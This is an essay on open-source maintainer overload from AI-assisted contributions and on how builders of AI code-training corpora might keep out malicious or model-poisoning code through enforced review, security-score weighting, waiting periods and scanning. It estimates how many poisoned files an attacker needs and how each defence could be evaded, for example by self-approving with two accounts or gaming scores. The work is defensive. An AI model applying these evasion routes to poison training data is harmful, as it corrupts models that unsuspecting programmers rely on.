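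Of the more than 500 respondents to the agency's survey, a third worked alone, and almost three quarters of the projects had three or fewer maintainers, according to GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund*. Across all open-source software, the share of one-person projects is probably much higher. Open Source Security (2025) looked at 11.8 million projects tracked by the service ecosyste.ms. About 7 million had a single maintainer, and the number of maintainers was unknown for another 4 million, so roughly 90% of the projects with a known number had only one. On npm, about 900,000 people maintained more than 4 million one-person projects, or over four each. Many of these projects are probably tiny or abandoned, which means less work for their maintainers but also that nobody is watching them.

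Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. The most common reasons were other demands on their time, loss of interest and burnout.

### More pull requests to read

AI has made it much easier to write a pull request. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports that 59% of maintainers had seen contributions grow since generative AI became common. They estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were "AI slop", or low-quality work generated with AI. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31%.

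Large projects have more reviewers, but AI-assisted contributions still seem to strain them. Carter writes in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that 64% of maintainers on large projects thought these contributions had made reviews take longer, and that burnout had replaced code quality as their main worry.

These are estimates from a survey of 234 people, not counts. Maintainers may also disagree about which requests are slop.

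Contributions written with AI aren't necessarily bad. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a library for building text terminals, involve AI. Early AI fixes were often wrong, but over the past year most have come close to what the project needed.

Something similar happened with security reports at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, said in 2025 that AI slop was overwhelming the project. By April 2026, he said the slop reports had stopped and a growing number of very good ones were arriving, nearly all written with AI's help. But maintainers still need time to check a good report and fix the flaw it describes.

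AI can also help maintainers review contributions, and three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey used it for this. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared projects before and after they adopted GitHub's AI reviewer in 2025, and found that it created more work for maintainers overall. Reviews of people's pull requests became faster, but the projects also received many more requests. Contributions from people later declined, while the increase in requests from bots continued, and bot requests took longer to review and merge.

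The main danger to a training corpus is that a maintainer with more to read gives each change less attention. In the product *r* × *c* × *t*, this lowers *c*, the chance that a reviewer catches malicious code. Reviewers may also lose useful clues. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a maintainer who used to see from a patch what had confused its author, and who says that language models now obscure this confusion. If every newcomer sends a polished patch with a long description, an attacker's polished patch doesn't stand out.

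### How projects have responded

The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026. By 2025 about a fifth of the reports were AI-generated, and many took hours to disprove. According to *Is AI Killing Open Source Software?* (Peters, 2026), curl runs on 15 billion devices and has seven maintainers.

Other projects have restricted pull requests. GitHub now lets maintainers accept them only from collaborators, people who already have permission to change the project's code. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that Flue and the drawing tool tldraw refuse all pull requests from outsiders, and that their maintainers prefer to use their own AI agents. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit, had almost 800 open pull requests by late June, and Vercel set up agents to help work through them.

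*My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) describes a milder approach at the database project DataFusion. Some people had sent ten or more pull requests in a day, so the project limited how many each person could have open. Lamb used to give newcomers priority but now plans to concentrate on people who use the software.

One maintainer told Afroz and colleagues that the maintainer's project had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years. *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026) reports that ESLint, a tool for checking JavaScript code, has stopped paying contributors.

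Formal rules are still uncommon. About a third of the projects in the Linux Foundation survey had a policy allowing AI-assisted contributions, and one in ten banned them. About a quarter of maintainers had no way of checking AI-assisted code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a common compromise in which contributors may use AI but must understand and take responsibility for what they submit.

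A project can also require newcomers to find someone to vouch for them. *Is Open Source Still Worth It in 2026?* mentions Vouch, a tool for this by Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty. Vouching would stop many careless strangers, but Jia Tan could easily have found a voucher after a few months of useful patches.

Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that these restrictions reduce the number of submissions without solving the problem of trust. The attackers behind the xz attack and the Shai-Hulud worm published malicious releases from accounts that the projects already trusted. A ban on outside pull requests would have stopped the malicious request at ETHcode, but not someone who had stolen Ben's token.

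Restrictions could even make takeovers easier in the long run. Collin accepted Jia Tan's help partly because he had nobody else. A maintainer who turns away newcomers may save several hours a week now but have no trusted successor when they burn out.

### Who should do the checking

Under many open-source licences, maintainers owe nothing to people who copy their code, which they provide "as is" and without a warranty. Lamb's plan to put users first fits this view, although Lamb wasn't writing about AI training. A company that copies DataFusion only to train a model doesn't report bugs or help fix them, so it has a weak claim on Lamb's time.

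The strongest reply is that if a model learns an unsafe habit from Ben's project, its bad suggestions harm programmers who never chose to rely on Ben. This gives Ben a reason to respond when someone reports malicious code, but it doesn't create a duty to inspect every change on behalf of AI companies. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026) reports that researchers and industry professionals at a workshop listed what maintainers are accountable for as an open question.

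Vlad Miricioiu, who works on the Open Source Pledge, thinks companies should pay the maintainers they depend on. The pledge asks companies for $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. In RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026), Miricioiu says the pledge has raised $7.2 million. GitHub similarly argues that everyone benefits from open-source software but too few feel responsible for paying for it. Neither argument is specifically about AI training, but AI companies also use open-source software in addition to training on it.

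There is some evidence that pay goes with better security. Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* gives these figures from Tidelift's survey:

| Practice | Paid maintainers | Unpaid maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | 76% | 68% |
| Automated code analysis | 75% | 59% |
| A plan for handling vulnerability reports | 66% | 43% |
| Signed releases and provenance | 50% | 28% |

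Tidelift's business was paying maintainers, so it had an interest in this result. Companies may also prefer to pay people who are already careful, in which case the money explains only part of the difference.

The best objection to relying on payment is that it can't cover most of a corpus. The pledge's $7.2 million would come to about four cents per repository if it were divided among the 173 million in The Stack v3's training set. Paying the people who write good projects also does nothing about an attacker's own repository. How companies pay matters too, because a reward for each vulnerability report can attract people who want the reward without doing the work.

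These objections are weaker if the company does the checking itself. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that companies looking for security flaws should send maintainers tested fixes instead of raw reports, and should judge success by the number of fixes accepted per hour of maintainers' time. A corpus builder could apply the same standard to malware. If its scanner flagged Ben's repository, someone at the company would confirm the problem, tell Ben which commit was malicious, and send a tested fix.

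Platforms and registries could also act as gatekeepers, because an attacker who avoids every maintainer still has to publish somewhere. Ohm and colleagues expected researchers to develop tools for scanning entire registries, and wanted protections such as two-factor login to be on by default where possible. The strongest objection is that registry operators are also short of time. PyPI's maintainers said they could spare about 20 minutes a week to check alarms. GitHub has far more money, but a malware scan there wouldn't flag sample projects that teach an obsolete way to protect passwords.

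Lozhkov and colleagues kept only pull requests that someone had approved or merged, and so came closest to treating maintainers' decisions as the best signal available. This is reasonable because a maintainer knows the project and can notice, for example, that an album page lacks a check. But Chiang's examples show that an attacker can acquire a maintainer's authority. A merge is still useful evidence, but most code in a broad corpus has no such decision attached to it, so a corpus builder who made merges the only safeguard would have to discard most of the data.

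### Training only on projects with enforced review

A builder could accept a repository only if its settings require a second person to approve every change. This rule would have excluded most of the PolinRider repositories, which belonged to individuals, and the projects in the Megalodon campaign that let attackers push straight to the default branch. It would also exclude model-targeted poison that someone publishes alone.

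An attacker could get around the rule by creating a project with two accounts and approving their own changes. The rule would also let in planted vulnerabilities that an honest reviewer missed, and code from projects where a thief had briefly switched off the requirement, as happened at LiteLLM.

If the builder kept only repositories that require review, it would probably discard more than eight in nine, because only about one GitHub repository in nine has ever had a closed pull request, and fewer still require review. The share of code lost would be smaller, because projects with several contributors tend to contain more code. But even keeping only repositories with at least five stars made BigCode's model worse at programming, and requiring review could do more damage.

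This is also the only one of the four proposals that would require much more of maintainers. A sole maintainer who wanted their project included would have to recruit a second person and wait for that person to approve every change. Many would have no reason to bother, especially if they didn't want AI companies to use their code.

### Weighting by security scores

The OpenSSF Scorecard tool checks a project's security practices, such as branch protection and code review, and scores it from 0 to 10. A builder could include more code from projects with high scores without excluding the others.

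Suppose the builder keeps each file with a probability equal to its project's score divided by ten. A file from a project that scores 8 then has an 80% chance of inclusion, and a file from a project that scores 2 has a 20% chance. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned files in the corpus and publishes them in projects that score 2 would have to publish about 1,250. This is more work, but not much of an obstacle for someone with automated tools.

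The attacker could also raise the score by adopting the practices that Scorecard rewards. The scores measure how people run a project, not whether they are honest. Scores might help more against stolen accounts, because a project with strong branch protection is harder to alter with one stolen token.

If the average score were 5, this method would discard half the files. The builder could avoid that loss by training on all the code once and repeating files from projects with high scores, but then the training data would include all the poisoned code. Either version would favour projects with money and several maintainers, and give less weight to many useful one-person projects.

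Scorecard can assess a public repository without its maintainers' help, so the proposal needn't create work for them. Lippert reports that 30% of maintainers already work with Scorecard. But if AI companies used the scores, others might start judging projects by them too, and maintainers could feel pressure to spend their limited time raising their scores.

### Waiting before using new code

A corpus builder can wait before using new code and drop whatever registries or maintainers remove in the meantime. This uses other people's discoveries without giving them more work. A company that delays installing a package may also delay the discovery of malware in it, but a corpus builder doesn't run the code, so its waiting doesn't make anyone else less safe.

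Suppose a builder collects every new package on the day it appears, holds it for 67 days and discards it if the registry has removed it by then. The median in Ohm's collection was 67 days. If registries removed each package as soon as someone publicly reported it, the wait would exclude half of the malicious packages that people ever find. It would exclude none of the rest, which include every package that nobody finds. In general:

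share excluded = share ever found × share of those found during the wait

There doesn't seem to be a comparable median for 2025 or 2026. The best newer evidence is the 2023 study of 861 malicious PyPI packages, in which 28% had been available for more than two months before discovery. The median was therefore under two months, and a two-month wait would have excluded about 72% of the packages.

| Wait | Evidence | Excluded if people eventually find all malicious packages | If they find half | If they find a tenth |
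|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 days | Packages from 2015 to 2019 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Two months | PyPI packages in the 2023 study | 72% | 36% | 7% |

If the median has since fallen to one day, a one-day wait would exclude half of the malicious packages that people find. A longer wait might exclude few more, because many of the rest could be obscure packages like function-flag, whose malicious version was still available after 429 days.

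Waiting also helps less when a builder copies a whole registry at once, because the copy contains a disproportionate number of long-lived malicious packages. Suppose one malicious package appears each day and they stay up for a mean of 209 days, as in Ohm's collection. About 209 will be available on any given day. A builder who accepts only packages at least 67 days old will exclude at most 67 of them, or about 34 if half of the newer ones have already been removed. The wait therefore removes between 16% and 32% of the malicious packages in the copy, rather than half.

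A 67-day wait would have kept out the backdoored xz releases, which Freund reported after 33 days, but not the malicious version of event-stream, which lasted 78 days. The wait would have done little about the University of Minnesota's honest mistakes, some of which stayed in the kernel for years. It wouldn't stop model-targeted poison unless somebody recognised it and had it removed.

Waiting is harder to apply to GitHub. Attackers can forge commit dates, so the builder would have to count the wait from when its own crawler first saw the code, or use GitHub's push records. Maintainers also edit files constantly, and the builder can't easily tell whether an edit removed something malicious. It could copy each repository twice, 67 days apart, and keep only the file versions that appear in both copies. The second crawl would cost money, and the builder would lose files that changed in between.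 That loss would probably be modest, because 58% of the files in The Stack v2 had never changed.

### Scanning by the corpus builder

Scanning also requires no extra effort from maintainers, and it works on repositories that nobody reviews. A corpus builder can tolerate more false alarms than a registry can, so it could use a sensitive detector and accept losing perhaps a tenth of the harmless files.

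Malware scanners are weakest against planted vulnerabilities and code meant to poison models. An AI reviewer might do better, because it can judge what a model would learn from code as well as what the code does when it runs. For example, it could recognise that sample projects use an obsolete way to protect passwords, even if it couldn't tell whether the author meant harm. Whoever is building the training set could then label the files as outdated instead of deleting them, and the model might learn not to copy them.

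The cost looks manageable for a large company. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens, having a model read all 4.9 trillion training tokens in The Stack v3 once would cost about $490,000. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the code, the builder would lose about 49 billion tokens. Flaws that are visible only to a reader who knows the rest of the project are a harder problem. A model given only the album page might have no evidence that every other page checks whether the viewer has permission, and having it read whole projects would cost more.

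Scanning would also work well with a waiting period. Security companies would have time to publish reports of new attacks, and the builder could search its copy for those attacks before anyone trained on it.

BigCode, which trained StarCoder2, has reported scanning the first two versions of The Stack for malware, which is one of the four proposals. Its published accounts don't describe requiring enforced review, weighting code by Scorecard results or holding new code back for a fixed period. The companies behind the most capable models publish too little about their training data for outsiders to know whether they do any of the four.
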